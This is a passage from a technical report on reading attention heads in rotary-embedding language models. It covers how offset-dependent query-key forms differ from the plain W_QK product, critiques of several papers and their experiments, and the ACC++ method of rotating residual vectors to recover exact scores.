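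All of these numbers describe a rotary head only at offset 0. O'Desky's theorem that the symmetric part has equally many positive and negative eigenvalues holds at every offset, because rotating the queries doesn't change the rank conditions it relies on. Symmetric energy and head type, however, can change with the offset. For example, suppose a head has W_Q = W_K, with orthogonal rows of equal length. Every cosine part A_b is then symmetric and every sine part C_b antisymmetric, so the symmetric energy at offset δ is the average of cos²(ω_b δ) over the planes. With 64 planes and a base of 10,000, it falls from 1 at offset 0 to 0.95 at offset 1 and 0.65 at offset 100.

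If the same head used only a plane of frequency 1, its symmetric energy would already be 0.29 at offset 1. Its type would also change, because the symmetric part at offset 3 is −0.99 times the symmetric part at offset 0, which turns its non-zero eigenvalues from all positive to all negative. A head that matches like with like at offset 0 would therefore lower the scores of such pairs at offset 3.

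One could repeat the symmetry measurement at every offset for little extra cost. O'Desky uses the identity

symmetric energy = 1/2 + tr(B²) / (2‖B‖²),

where tr is the trace, the sum of the diagonal entries. For a rotary head, both quantities come from small matrices:

tr(B(δ)²) = tr((R(−δ) W_K W_Qᵀ)²) and ‖B(δ)‖² = tr(R(δ) W_Q W_Qᵀ R(−δ) W_K W_Kᵀ).

In Mistral these products are 128 × 128, while B(δ) is 5,120 × 5,120. Questions about a few summary numbers of a rotary head can therefore be answered without a substitute matrix.

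### Earlier studies of symmetry and spectra

O'Desky compares his results with three earlier studies. Migliarini examined a head of GPT-2, which doesn't use rotary embeddings, so W_QK is the correct matrix there. The other two studies include rotary models and use the plain product for them, as O'Desky does.

In *The underlying structures of self-attention*, Saponati, Sager and colleagues (2025) compared encoder models, which see the text on both sides of a missing token, with decoder models, which predict the next token from the ones before it. Their models include the rotary families LLaMA3, Mistral and Phi and the rotary encoder ModernBERT. They found that the matrices were more symmetric in encoders, and that decoders had more columns than rows of exceptional length.

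Their mathematical framework treats position as a vector added to the token embeddings, with no rotation. They also multiply the query and key weights of a whole layer at once, which sums the zero-offset matrices of all its heads. The model never uses this sum, because each head applies its own softmax. After removing a stray factor of 2 from the printed formula, their symmetry score equals 2E − 1, where E is O'Desky's symmetric energy, but their score is for a whole layer rather than a single head.

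The finding about long columns is more likely to hold at other offsets than the finding about symmetry. Column j of B(δ) is W_Qᵀ times a rotated copy of column j of W_K. Rotation doesn't change a column's length, so the length of column j of B(δ) is at least the length of column j of W_K times the smallest singular value of W_Q, and at most that length times the largest. If W_K weights one coordinate of the residual stream far more heavily than the rest, the matching column of B(δ) tends to be long at every offset. Rotation can break symmetry, though, as the example with W_Q = W_K shows.

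Darveshi (2025), in *Spectral taxonomy of QK circuits in transformer models*, computed the singular values of W_QK for models in the Qwen3, Gemma-2, Mistral and Llama 3 families, including the largest, Llama 3.1 405B. All of them are rotary, and the analysis doesn't mention rotation. Darveshi grouped the heads into six classes by the distribution of their squared singular values and found that the average distribution in each class closely follows a gamma distribution, a standard two-parameter curve for positive numbers. (O'Desky describes this as a fit to the absolute values of eigenvalues, which for a non-symmetric matrix are different quantities.)

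Darveshi also found patterns across layers. In Llama 3.1 405B, for example, layers 33 to 48 have distributions with unusually thin tails.

To avoid decomposing a huge matrix, Darveshi first decomposes W_Q and W_K separately. In this report's notation, W_Q = U_Q Σ_Q V_Qᵀ and W_K = U_K Σ_K V_Kᵀ, and the non-zero singular values of W_QK are those of the h × h matrix Σ_Q U_Qᵀ U_K Σ_K. For a rotary head at offset δ, one only has to insert the rotation:

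Σ_Q U_Qᵀ R(−δ) U_K Σ_K.

The determinant of a rotation is 1, so the product of the h singular values is the same at every offset. Their spread can change a great deal. Take a head with one plane and the three residual dimensions verb, noun and article, with

W_Q = [1 0 0; 0 0.1 0] and W_K = [0 0 0.1; 0 1 0].

The matrix has singular values 0.1 and 0.1 at offset 0, and 1 and 0.01 after a quarter turn. Their product is 0.01 in both cases, but the first spectrum is flat and the second is dominated by one direction. Darveshi's classes depend on the shape of the spectrum, so for rotary models they describe a head's behaviour only at offset 0, and the head may belong to a different class at other distances.

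### SVD-Attention and its three arguments

Unlike these studies, *SVD-Attention* (Sanyal, Chen and colleagues, 2026) discusses the problem openly. It aims to measure how much of its rank a head actually uses. The method decomposes W_QK into pieces σ_i u_i v_iᵀ and measures the variance of tokens from sample texts along each u_i and v_i. The importance of a piece is σ_i times the square root of the product of the two variances. The method keeps the most important pieces until they account for a share 1 − ε of the total and discards the rest.

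Sanyal and colleagues call W_QK a proxy in Llama-2-7B, which rotates its queries and keys, and acknowledge that the real interaction is a family of matrices, one for each offset. They give three reasons for trusting the proxy. First, the rotation acts after W_Q and W_K, so it can't make a head read a direction of the residual stream that those matrices ignore. Second, rotation preserves length, so the error from discarding pieces has a bound that doesn't depend on distance. Third, if all tokens look alike along a discarded piece, removing it loses at most a preference for certain distances, which carries no information about the tokens.

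The claim about input directions is true, but it doesn't justify ranking pieces by their singular values σ_i, because they measure only how strongly the head pairs those directions at offset 0. In the one-plane head above, a verb's score with a noun is 0 at offset 0 but rises to 1 after a quarter turn. If the head had other planes with singular values near 1, the two pieces from this plane would rank near the bottom, even though they produce one of the head's strongest matches at some distances.

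The claim about distance preferences understates the loss for previous-token heads. Such a head's whole function is to prefer one distance. Its queries and keys hardly vary between tokens, so the variance factors give little weight to the directions it depends on.

The loss can also include content. At offset 0, each u_i interacts only with its own v_i, because they are singular vectors of B(0). At other offsets, u_iᵀ B(δ) v_j can be nonzero for j ≠ i. Suppose every destination token has the same component c along u_i. Removing u_i then also removes the terms c (v_j·x_source) u_iᵀ B(δ) v_j, which depend on the source token's content. Heads that attend to a start marker regardless of the destination can rely on such terms.

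### Testing the error bound

Let q and k be the exact query and key, and q* and k* their replacements after the method discards some pieces. Sanyal and colleagues show that the error in the score is at most

‖q − q*‖ ‖k‖ + ‖q*‖ ‖k − k*‖

at every offset. The inequality is correct, but it contains no σ_i. In the one-plane head above, discarding both pieces removes the whole query of the verb and the whole key of the noun. Both singular values were only 0.1, yet the bound is 1, and the score really does change by 1 after a quarter turn. The error has a uniform limit, but a small singular value doesn't make that limit small.

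There is also a conflict about coordinates. Sanyal and colleagues note that their argument requires the model to apply the rotation in the original head coordinates. But the replacement weights they print are, in this report's notation,

W_Q* = √Σ Uᵀ and W_K* = √Σ Vᵀ,

restricted to the kept pieces and padded with zeros where the code expects h dimensions. The head's coordinates are now the singular pieces, in order of importance. This is a change of basis of the kind that preserves W_QK and changes the other forms.

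The effect can occur even if the method discards nothing. In the two-plane head with frequencies 1 and 0.01, suppose the slow plane matches verbs with nouns at strength 2 and the fast plane matches nouns with articles at strength 1. If the method ranks the verb–noun piece first because it has the larger singular value, the printed weights put that piece in the first head dimension and the noun–article piece in the second. Pairing neighbouring dimensions then puts both pieces in the fast plane.

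| Offset δ | Verb with noun, original weights | Verb with noun, replacement weights |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| 1 | 2.00 | 1.08 |
| 2 | 2.00 | −0.83 |
| 3 | 2.00 | −1.98 |

The inequality still holds, because its right-hand side is 5.66 at every offset. But ‖q − q*‖ now mostly measures the change of coordinates instead of what the method discarded, and it stays large even when the method keeps every piece. The error is zero at offset 0 and grows over the next few tokens, the pattern Sanyal and colleagues say their argument rules out.

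The fix is to replace W_Q by W_Q P_U and W_K by W_K P_V, where P_U projects onto the kept directions u_i and P_V onto the kept v_i. This gives the same truncated matrix at offset 0 and leaves the head coordinates unchanged. The form at any other offset becomes P_U B(δ) P_V, which equals B(δ) if the method keeps every direction. The bound then measures only the discarded part. However, the queries and keys still have h dimensions, so this version no longer reduces computation as the smaller weights were meant to.

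### What the Llama-2 results support

Sanyal and colleagues also tested the proxy by running the model. They truncated layers 8 to 11, which their method marks as redundant, and compared the result with truncating layers 4 to 7, using ε = 0.1 both times. WikiText-2 is a set of Wikipedia articles, MMLU is a multiple-choice exam, and the TruthfulQA score measures how much the model's answers overlap with reference answers.

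| Measure | Baseline | Layers 8–11 truncated | Layers 4–7 truncated |
|---|---|---|---|
| WikiText-2 perplexity (lower is better) | 5.47 | 5.58 | 8.11 |
| MMLU accuracy | 45.30% | 44.65% | 40.85% |
| TruthfulQA overlap | 0.536 | 0.495 | not reported |

Truncating layers 8 to 11 adds 0.02 to the average loss per token, which is the natural logarithm of perplexity, while truncating layers 4 to 7 adds 0.39. The method clearly picked the safer of the two groups of layers, although truncating them still lowered the TruthfulQA score by 8%.

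Sanyal and colleagues conclude that the proxy still works under rotation, since a failing proxy would have led to damage in both groups. This doesn't follow, because heads differ in how much they depend on fast planes, and layers 4 to 7 may contain more heads for which W_QK is a poor guide. The damage there could come from discarding pieces that matter at other offsets, from a real need for the full rank, or from both.

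If the experiment used the weights as printed, part of the damage in both groups may come from the change of coordinates rather than the discarded pieces. Setting ε = 0 would separate the two effects, because perplexity would stay at 5.47 in the original coordinates but would generally change with the printed weights.

Their experiment therefore supports using the zero-offset matrix only to rank these two groups of layers by how safely one can truncate them. It doesn't test whether W_QK predicts where any particular head attends. The researchers leave to future work a decomposition of the whole family and a version for heads that share keys.

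### Averaging over a window of offsets

If one matrix has to represent N offsets, the natural choice is the one with the smallest total squared error. Let B̄ be the average of B(0), …, B(N − 1). For any other matrix X,

Σ_δ ‖B(δ) − X‖² = Σ_δ ‖B(δ) − B̄‖² + N ‖B̄ − X‖².

The cross term vanishes because the differences B(δ) − B̄ add up to zero. The first sum doesn't involve X, so the total is smallest when X = B̄. The same argument works for any fixed pair of residual vectors. Their average score over the window is the constant that best fits their N scores, and B̄ gives this constant for every pair.

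The average has a closed formula. Plane b's share of B(δ) is the real part of e^(−iω_b δ)(A_b + iC_b), so only the exponential needs averaging. It forms a geometric series, and its sum gives

(1/N) Σ_δ e^(−iω_b δ) = s_b e^(−iω_b (N−1)/2), with s_b = sin(Nω_b/2) / (N sin(ω_b/2)).

Averaging a plane over the window therefore gives its form at the middle offset, (N − 1)/2, multiplied by s_b. We can build B̄ by rotating each plane of W_K to the middle offset, scaling it by s_b and multiplying by W_Qᵀ, which takes hardly more computation than W_QK.

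The size of s_b shows which planes survive. For a window of 1,000 offsets:

| Frequency ω_b (radians per token) | Full turns in the window | Size of s_b |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 159 | 0.001 |
| 0.01 | 1.6 | 0.19 |
| 0.001 | 0.16 | 0.96 |
| 0.0001 | 0.016 | 1.00 |

Averaging over a window of N offsets nearly cancels the planes that make many turns within the window and leaves those that barely turn almost unchanged. The factor that scales each plane drops below one half at a frequency of about 3.8/N radians per token. In a head with 64 planes and a base of 10,000, a window of 1,000 offsets keeps 25 planes at more than half strength.

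Even so, the average is more accurate than the zero-offset matrix over a long window. For a head that spreads its strength evenly over these 64 planes, with W_Q and W_K each having orthogonal rows of equal length, the squared error of B̄ over 1,000 offsets is 66% of the total squared size of the forms. For B(0) it is 142%, worse than the 100% that a matrix of zeros would give. In a fast plane, B(0) is often close to the opposite of the true form, so leaving the plane out adds less error than including it at the wrong angle.

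Trained heads should do better than this evenly spread example, because their longest queries and keys tend to be in the frequency band. For the bands that Oka and colleagues measured, averaging over the whole training length keeps between 66% and 98% of the strength but loses the change with distance inside the window. For example, if a query and key are aligned at offset zero in a plane of frequency 0.001, the plane's contribution falls from 1.00 to 0.54 over 1,000 tokens, and the average replaces this curve with 0.84. The averaged plane no longer favours near tokens over far ones.

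Averaging over offsets completely hides a previous-token head. In the two-plane version, the score peaked at 2.00, but its average over 1,000 offsets is −0.05, so the average doesn't show that the pair ever matches well. W_QK still gives a score of 1.54. Averaging would also remove the fast planes of the apostrophe head in Gemma 7B.

Squared error is also an imperfect objective, because it counts constant shifts in a destination's scores, which the softmax ignores. The formula gives every offset the same weight, though a head may put most of its attention on the last twenty tokens. Weighting the offsets is easy, because the weighted average minimises the weighted error by the same derivation. But choosing good weights requires knowing where the head attends, which is usually what the analyst is trying to find out.

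### Keeping a few offsets

Using a separate matrix for each of a few offsets avoids the cancellation. Each matrix is exact at its own offset, and for a given destination, scores from different matrices enter the same softmax, so they are directly comparable.

In principle, two samples are enough to recover everything, because O'Desky's result about the forms at distances 0 and 1 carries over from the head space to the residual stream if W_Q and W_K have full rank:

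B(δ) = (B(1) B(0)⁺)^δ B(0),

where B(0)⁺ is the pseudoinverse, which undoes B(0) on the directions it uses. The product B(1)B(0)⁺ equals W_Qᵀ R(−1) (W_Qᵀ)⁺, and each further multiplication adds one more step of rotation. The difficulty is therefore in reading the family, since nobody can see from two token tables what the table for offset 40 contains.

*Attention feature tables in Gemma 2 residual streams*, a LessWrong forum post, gives a small example of sampling. It studies layer 13 of Gemma 2 2B with sparse autoencoders, networks that rewrite a residual vector as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. These directions are called features, and each has a short description. For every head, the post scores about 16,000 features against one another using the plain product, ignoring the rotation.

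The author then used the constant vector that the autoencoder adds to every reconstruction to estimate the average residual vector x̄, and scored it against itself at several distances δ. This gives the offset curve K(δ) = x̄ᵀ B(δ) x̄ without running the model, because x̄ comes from the autoencoder's weights. Head 0 appeared to be mostly a previous-token head, and the other heads' scores fell off more slowly with distance.

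The curve changes how to read the feature tables. The largest entry has magnitude 0.10 for head 0 and 0.33 for head 7. The author suggests that head 0 might gather general information from many tokens. But its table describes a token attending to itself, and a previous-token head mostly uses offset 1. Recomputing the table with B(1) would show whether the weak, puzzling matches come from the head or from the choice of offset. For head 7, 15 of the 31 largest entries pair a feature with itself. If the planes behind these matches rotate slowly, as the gentler curve suggests, the table should stay roughly valid for nearby tokens.

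The curve can also guide the choice of offsets. Given x̄, each plane needs only two numbers, x̄ᵀ A_b x̄ and x̄ᵀ C_b x̄. Evaluating K(δ) at all 8,192 offsets then takes about a million multiplications for a 128-dimensional head, and one can fill token tables only at the peaks. Choosing the offsets in advance is riskier because it can miss peaks. Sampling offsets 0 to 4 would cover the short-range heads that Cheng and colleagues found in all three of their models, but would miss the Qwen heads with weak peaks more than 800 tokens back. In the fast planes, the value at one offset is also a poor guide to the values at neighbouring offsets, since a plane of frequency 1 can change its contribution by up to 96% of |q||k| from one offset to the next.

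Sampling fails when the preferred offset depends on the destination token, as in the number puzzle. The average query mixes the preferred offsets for different numbers, so the peaks of K(δ) may not match any of them, and a fixed list of offsets misses every number that isn't on it. Reading such a head requires a separate curve for each destination token, x_destᵀ B(δ) x̄, with the average vector only on the source side. This is easy in the first layer, where the destination vectors are the token embeddings. In later layers, one first has to know how the residual stream represents each number.

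## Can weights alone show which heads depend on distance?

Choosing between one matrix and several would be easier if the weights showed which heads change most with the offset. Bento proposes a score for this in an extended abstract accepted at a NeurIPS 2026 workshop. The score, ρ, compares the change in a head's form with its size at offset 0:

ρ = average over δ in {1, 2, 4, 8, …} of ‖B(δ) − B(0)‖² / ‖B(0)‖²,

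where the offsets double up to the context length L. Bento samples powers of two because the rotation frequencies are also spaced by a constant factor. A context of 4,096 tokens gives 13 offsets.

The calculation never needs a D × D matrix. With S = R(−δ) − I, where I is the identity, the numerator is

‖B(δ) − B(0)‖² = tr(Sᵀ W_Q W_Qᵀ S W_K W_Kᵀ),

which involves only h × h matrices. Because ρ depends only on the forms, the rotations and rescalings within planes that preserve B(δ) also preserve ρ. Multiplying W_Q or W_K by a constant leaves it unchanged too, so ρ gives no indication of whether the scores are large enough to produce sharp attention.

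### Capacity and use

Bento proves that ρ = 0 exactly when B(δ) = B(0) at every sampled offset, because an average of non-negative terms is zero only if every term is zero. For any pair of residual vectors, the head's score is then the same at every sampled offset. A fully rotary head with full-rank weights can't have ρ = 0. If B(1) equalled B(0), W_Q and W_K would cancel and leave R(−1) = I, which is false.

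Bento describes ρ as a measure of capacity rather than use. A head with a high ρ can respond to distance but may not do so on a given text. The squared Frobenius norm ‖B(δ) − B(0)‖² is the average squared change in score when the coordinates of both residual vectors are independent standard normal numbers. Real residual vectors are far from random, and they may rarely point in the directions in which the head's form changes most.

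Urrutia, Salas and colleagues (2025) show in *Decoupling Positional and Symbolic Attention Behavior in Transformers* that, in the extreme case where all the keys in a text are identical, a head's scores can depend only on the offset, whatever its weights. They also measured how positional and how symbolic each head in Gemma 2 2B was by giving the model a list of 256 people and their favourite colours and swapping blocks of the text. Symbolic heads relied on slow planes and positional heads on moderately fast ones. Heads that relied on the very fastest planes scored high on both measures, which the paper proves is possible only when attention is nearly uniform. A head with a high ρ could therefore be spreading its attention evenly instead of picking out a distance.

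### What ρ measures in terms of frequencies

In terms of the cosine and sine parts,

B(δ) − B(0) = Σ_b [(cos(ω_b δ) − 1) A_b + sin(ω_b δ) C_b].

Suppose that the two rows of W_Q in each plane are orthogonal and equally long, and that rows from different planes are orthogonal as well. Then A_b and C_b have the same squared size, E_b, and the cross terms vanish. (It is enough for either W_Q or W_K to satisfy these conditions.) Plane b contributes

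E_b [(1 − cos(ω_b δ))² + sin²(ω_b δ)] = 2(1 − cos(ω_b δ)) E_b

to the numerator, and E_b to the denominator. So ρ is a weighted average over the planes of 2(1 − cos(ω_b δ)), itself averaged over the sampled offsets, with weights E_b.

The toy head from the first section has one rotary plane and meets the condition because the rows of its W_Q are orthogonal and have length 1. At offset 0, its squared scores add up to 2² + 1² = 5. At offset δ, the squared changes add up to 10(1 − cos(ωδ)), and dividing by 5 gives the formula. The table compares a fast and a slow version of this head over a context of 4,096 tokens.

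| Offset δ | Relative change, ω = 1 | Relative change, ω = 0.001 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.92 | less than 0.0001 |
| 4 | 3.31 | less than 0.0001 |
| 32 | 0.33 | 0.001 |
| 1,024 | 0.03 | 0.96 |
| 4,096 | 0.39 | 3.16 |
| ρ, the average over all 13 offsets | 1.91 | 0.57 |

The fast head's scores change a lot from one token to the next. The slow head's scores hardly change over dozens of tokens, and the three longest offsets account for 95% of its ρ. With a context of 512 tokens, its ρ would be only 0.03. Low ρ therefore means that most of the head's strength lies in planes that turn little over most of the sampled range.

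For comparison, a head with 64 planes, a base of 10,000 and equal strength in each plane has a ρ of about 1.0 over 4,096 tokens. Random weights should give nearly the same value, since long random rows are almost orthogonal and almost equal in length.

The weighting only approximately preserves the order of the frequencies. A plane of frequency 0.1 counts for 1.19, slightly less than the 1.25 for a plane of frequency 0.01. At offset 64, the faster plane has turned 6.4 radians, just over a full turn, so it is almost back where it started. It is also close to a whole number of turns at offsets 128 and 256. Adding offsets between the powers of two would reduce this effect.

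In *How Data Shapes RoPE Frequency Usage*, Wu, Liu and Jadbabaie (2026) use the same factor, 1 − cos(θr) for frequency θ and distance r, to measure how well a plane separates distances. They average it over the distances that matter for a task instead of over powers of two. They prove that if those distances extend up to W, the best frequency is π/W among those that turn by no more than half a circle within W. They also trained small models on sequences made of blocks of related tokens, varying the block length from 32 to 2,048. The typical learned frequency fell as 3.02 divided by the block length, close to the predicted constant, π. This suggests that trained weights record the distances over which information was useful.

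They also warn against treating slow planes as free of position, since these planes still encode distance, but more gradually.

The condition on the rows holds only roughly in real models. Chen and Yan measured the angle between each plane's two rows in eight models, including Mistral-7B. On average, the rows were nearly orthogonal after about the first three layers, though slightly less so in the last layer. They didn't test whether the rows also had equal lengths or whether different planes overlapped. Interpreting ρ in terms of frequency is therefore approximate, especially in early layers.

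### The test on induction heads

Bento compared ρ with each head's induction score, which comes from running the model on repeated random sequences. *Temporal Dependencies in In-Context Learning* (2026) describes a common way to compute such a score.

The prompt is a sequence of 1,000 common tokens repeated once. The score is the average attention from each token in the second copy to the token that followed its first occurrence, so a head that always attends there would score 1.

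| Model | Spearman correlation of ρ with induction score | Ten strongest induction heads lie within |
|---|---|---|
| SmolLM2-135M | −0.74 | lowest 14% of ρ |
| TinyLlama-1.1B | −0.71 | lowest 7% |
| SmolLM2-1.7B | −0.55 | lowest 17% |
| Mistral-7B | −0.59 | lowest 30% |

These Spearman correlations mean that heads with lower ρ tend to have higher induction scores in all four models. This fits the frequency reading, because an induction head has to match tokens however far back the earlier copy is.

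Part of the relationship may come from the test. With a repeat length of 1,000, the correct source is always 999 tokens back. If a head matched tokens well in a plane of frequency 0.01, its match would be reversed at that distance, because cos(9.99) is −0.84. It would get a low induction score even if it worked well at short range. A head that always attended 999 tokens back would get a perfect score without matching anything. Varying the repeat length would separate these cases, but the abstract doesn't mention any such test.

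Bento concludes that low ρ is necessary for induction but not sufficient. Mistral-7B has 1,024 heads, so about 300 fall in the lowest 30% by ρ, and ten of those are the strongest induction heads. Other heads that match content over long distances should also have low ρ. Zhou and colleagues, for example, argue that slow planes preserve the scores of retrieval heads, which attend to related tokens far back in a text. Bento's evidence that low ρ is necessary consists of a correlation and the ρ rankings of ten heads per model, which don't rule out weaker induction heads with high ρ.

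### What can push ρ up or down

A small denominator can make ρ large even in a slow head. The one-plane head from the discussion of singular values has scores of only 0.1 at offset 0, while its sine part contains a score of 1. If its plane turns at 0.001 radians per token, ρ is about 10 over 4,096 tokens, five times the value for the fast toy head. The one-plane head's scores still change slowly from one token to the next. The denominator can also be small if the cosine parts of different planes nearly cancel in W_QK. Dividing by the total squared size of all the cosine and sine parts would avoid this problem, because that total is zero only if every plane is empty.

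Terms that the softmax cancels can lower ρ. Suppose the fast toy head gains two unrotated dimensions in which every token has the same key, adding 45 to the squared size of W_QK. For each destination, these dimensions add the same number to every source's score, so the attention weights stay the same. But ρ falls from 1.91 to 0.19, which would make a strongly distance-dependent head look like a content head.

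Bento recognises this sensitivity but argues that weight decay, which penalises large weights during training, discourages components that don't affect the output. That argument covers only terms that cancel completely. The effect of the slow plane Jonasson found in Phi-1 almost cancels among nearby tokens but reduces attention to distant ones, so training can favour keeping planes like it. Such a plane could lower ρ in a head that mostly attends to nearby tokens.

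### The context-extension trial

Bento also tried using ρ to choose which heads to modify when extending a model's context. The trial used YaRN (Peng, Quesnelle and colleagues, 2023), a method for running a rotary model on longer texts than it was trained on. To extend the context by a factor s, YaRN divides the frequencies of the slowest planes by s, leaves the fastest planes unchanged and partly slows those in between. It also multiplies all scores by (0.1 ln s + 1)², which is 1.30 for s = 4.

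Bento applied YaRN with s = 4 to Mistral-7B, first to all heads and then only to the half with the highest ρ.

| Method | Perplexity at 512 tokens | Perplexity at 4,096 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Unmodified model | 7.63 | 5.44 |
| YaRN on all heads | 19.37 | 162.96 |
| YaRN on the half with the highest ρ | 12.92 | 130.34 |

Modifying half the heads increases the loss less than modifying all of them. It avoids 43% of the added loss per token at 512 tokens but only 7% at 4,096. Both versions are much worse than the unmodified model, which can already handle texts of either length. The trial therefore doesn't show that choosing heads by ρ helps with texts longer than the original context, which YaRN is designed to handle.

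Bento attributes the very high perplexities at 4,096 tokens to the context limit. This is hard to reconcile with the unmodified model's lower perplexity at 4,096 tokens than at 512. *Can formal argumentative reasoning enhance LLMs performances?* (2024) gives Mistral 7B's context as 8,000 tokens. *Mistral 7B* (2023) gives 4,096 tokens as the width of the model's sliding attention window, but a text of that length still fits inside the window.

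Peng and colleagues found far less damage when they applied YaRN with s = 4 to LLaMA 7B without further training. Perplexity rose from 4.05 to 4.19 at 2,048 tokens, the model's original context length. The two experiments used different models and texts, but the gap is large enough that Bento's setup may have a problem.

The choice of heads also has a simpler explanation than positional capacity. Heads with high ρ tend to have their strength concentrated in fast planes, which YaRN leaves unchanged, so the trial applied YaRN to the heads it changes least. Applying YaRN to a random half of the heads, and to the half with the lowest ρ, would show whether selecting by ρ makes a difference.

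Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *AdaRoPE*, give a reason to choose the other half. They argue that heads that gather information from the whole text need slower rotation as the context grows, while slowing a previous-token head makes its attention drift further back. They therefore learn separate frequencies and score scaling for each head. They report better results than YaRN on longer contexts, with less loss of performance on short ones.

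### Which controls are missing

The abstract covers four models of different sizes, all without biases, and reports a p-value below 10⁻⁴⁰ for every correlation. These p-values assume that heads are independent, but heads in the same layer train together, and groups of heads in Mistral-7B also share keys. *Fingerprint, Not Blueprint* estimates that dependence within layers inflates the variance of similar statistics by a factor of 3.6 to 6.9. Even at the upper end, Mistral's 1,024 heads would be equivalent to about 150 independent ones, and a correlation of −0.59 would still be very unlikely to arise by chance.

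Depth is a more serious concern. The first layer can't contain ordinary induction heads, because they read what earlier heads have written, and Chen and Yan found that the weights in early layers have a different structure. If early heads also have high ρ, they could produce much of the correlation by themselves. Computing the correlation within each layer would settle this, but the abstract doesn't report that. It also reports no comparison with random weights or with simpler scores such as a head's average frequency, and no experiment that changes a head to see whether its positional capacity matters.

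*Fingerprint, Not Blueprint* applies several of these controls to a different weight-only score, the share of a head's rotary weight that lies in its sine parts. This score's correlation with how strongly the head attends to the previous token is 0.53 in Pythia-410m, 0.42 in Pythia-1.4B and 0.50 in Llama 3 8B. As a placebo, the paper repeats the calculation with invented planes in three models without rotary embeddings and finds no significant correlation.

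The paper also tests whether the models use the sine parts by deleting them from one head at a time. In all three rotary models, the deletion that most harmed induction was in one of the two strongest previous-token heads. In Pythia-410m, it raised the loss on an induction task from 0.52 to 2.24. For between 92% and 99% of heads, the deletion barely affected the loss. These included other strong previous-token heads, possibly because several heads do the same job. A score computed from weights alone can narrow the search for heads that depend on distance, but in these models it took an experiment to find the ones that mattered.

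## Can the offset be moved from the matrix into the inputs?

When a model runs on a particular text, every token has a known position, so an analyst can account for the rotation exactly instead of approximating it with one matrix. *Pinpointing Attention-Causal Communication in Language Models* (Franco and Crovella, 2025) introduced attention-causal communication (ACC), which works this way. ACC combines a head's weights with the residual vectors from a single run and looks for the earlier parts of the model that make the head attend to a given token. ACC++, a 2026 revision, moves the rotation out of the head's matrix and into the vectors that the matrix compares.

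### Tracing attention through singular vectors

The residual vector that a head reads is the sum of the token's embedding and the outputs of earlier heads and feed-forward layers. Substituting this sum into the SVD form of the score, whose terms are σ_i (u_i·x_dest)(v_i·x_source), gives each earlier component's contribution along each singular direction.

*Sparse Attention Decomposition Applied to Circuit Tracing* (2024), the forerunner of ACC, used this split to study how GPT-2 Small identifies indirect objects, such as when it completes "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave the bottle to" with "Mary". The paper found meaning in the tokens' coordinates along the singular vectors, rather than in the vectors themselves.

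The softmax makes it hard to divide an attention weight among components, because every source's weight depends on all the other scores. ACC therefore replaces the weight with a linear quantity called relative attention. Franco and Crovella's poster on the method, *Why do attention heads attend where they do?*, defines it as the source's score minus the average score of the other available sources. ACC picks the smallest set of singular directions whose terms add up to the relative attention, then the smallest set of component outputs along those directions that does the same. If one of those components is itself a head, ACC repeats the procedure there. The result is a graph of components that Franco and Crovella call a circuit.

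Relative attention can give a component too much credit. Suppose a source scores 5, one rival scores 4 and eight other sources score −5, and one component lowered those eight from 0. That component accounts for 4.4 of the first source's 9 points of relative attention. But it raised that source's attention weight only from 0.70 to 0.73, because the eight sources already had little weight.

### A matrix for every offset

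In rotary models, the first version of ACC used a separate matrix for each offset, written here as B(δ). Gemma-2 2B has 208 heads and a 20-token prompt contains 20 offsets, so a full analysis needs 4,160 decompositions, compared with 208 for a model of the same size without rotation. Covering all 8,192 offsets would take 1.7 million. The compute is manageable for short prompts because each decomposition reduces to an h × h matrix, as in Darveshi's calculation.

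Comparing sources is harder because each source's matrix has its own singular vectors. The destination vector's component along "the third singular direction" is a different quantity for each source, so one can't ask how a single signal affects the whole row of scores.

ACC nevertheless produced circuits for two rotary models, Gemma-2 2B and Pythia-160M, that agreed with published circuits about as well as circuits from other methods did. It also identified signals responsible for attention sinks, which were in the destination token in an example from Gemma-2 2B and in the source token in one from GPT-2.

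### Rotating the residual vectors first

Gabriel Franco, Azalea Rohr, Lucas Tassis and Mark Crovella removed the separate matrices in *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, which introduced ACC++. In the notation used here, their idea is to define two D × D operators,

M_Q(m) = W_Q⁺ R(m) W_Q and M_K(n) = W_K⁺ R(n) W_K,

where W_Q⁺ is the pseudoinverse of W_Q, a D × h matrix. Reading M_Q(m) from right to left, W_Q takes the residual vector into the head space, R(m) rotates it there by the destination's position, and W_Q⁺ carries the result back to the residual stream.

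If W_Q has full rank h, then W_Q W_Q⁺ is the h × h identity. Multiplying by W_Q a second time therefore recovers the rotated query:

W_Q M_Q(m) x_dest = W_Q W_Q⁺ R(m) W_Q x_dest = R(m) W_Q x_dest.

The same steps on the other side give R(n) W_K x_source. The dot product of the two is

(M_Q(m) x_dest)ᵀ W_QK (M_K(n) x_source) = x_destᵀ W_Qᵀ R(−δ) W_K x_source = x_destᵀ B(δ) x_source.

This is the exact score at every offset, and W_QK is the only matrix between the two transformed vectors. Earlier uses of W_QK in place of B(δ) were approximations because they left the residual vectors unrotated.

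The same formula can include biases. A query with bias b_Q is W_Q x_dest + b_Q, which equals W_Q (x_dest + W_Q⁺ b_Q) under the full-rank assumption. ACC++ therefore adds the constant vector W_Q⁺ b_Q to every destination vector and W_K⁺ b_K to every source vector before applying the operators. The first version instead gave each residual vector an extra coordinate equal to 1, as O'Desky does.

The full-rank assumption is mild, but numerical accuracy also matters. If some rows of W_Q are nearly combinations of the others, W_Q W_Q⁺ may differ from the identity in computer arithmetic. The usual measure of this risk is the condition number, the ratio of a matrix's largest singular value to its smallest. The reported condition numbers for GPT-2 Small, Pythia-160M and Gemma-2 2B are below 1,000 for every head, and usually far below. At 1,000, the calculation loses about three digits of precision.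 This leaves about four digits in 32-bit arithmetic but almost none in the 16-bit formats used to store many models, so the calculation should use at least 32 bits.

### What happens to the singular directions

With these operators, each head needs only one SVD. The destination's transformed vector is also the same for every source, so one signal in the destination now has a well-defined effect on the whole row of scores. This probably matters more than the saved computation.

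The operators can equally well act on the singular vectors, which shows where the dependence on position has gone. Write

u_i(m) = M_Q(m)ᵀ u_i and v_i(n) = M_K(n)ᵀ v_i.

The score is then the sum over i of σ_i (u_i(m)·x_dest)(v_i(n)·x_source), where x_dest and x_source are the original residual vectors. The residual-stream direction for the i-th singular vector changes with the token's absolute position, whereas B(δ) depended only on the distance between the tokens.

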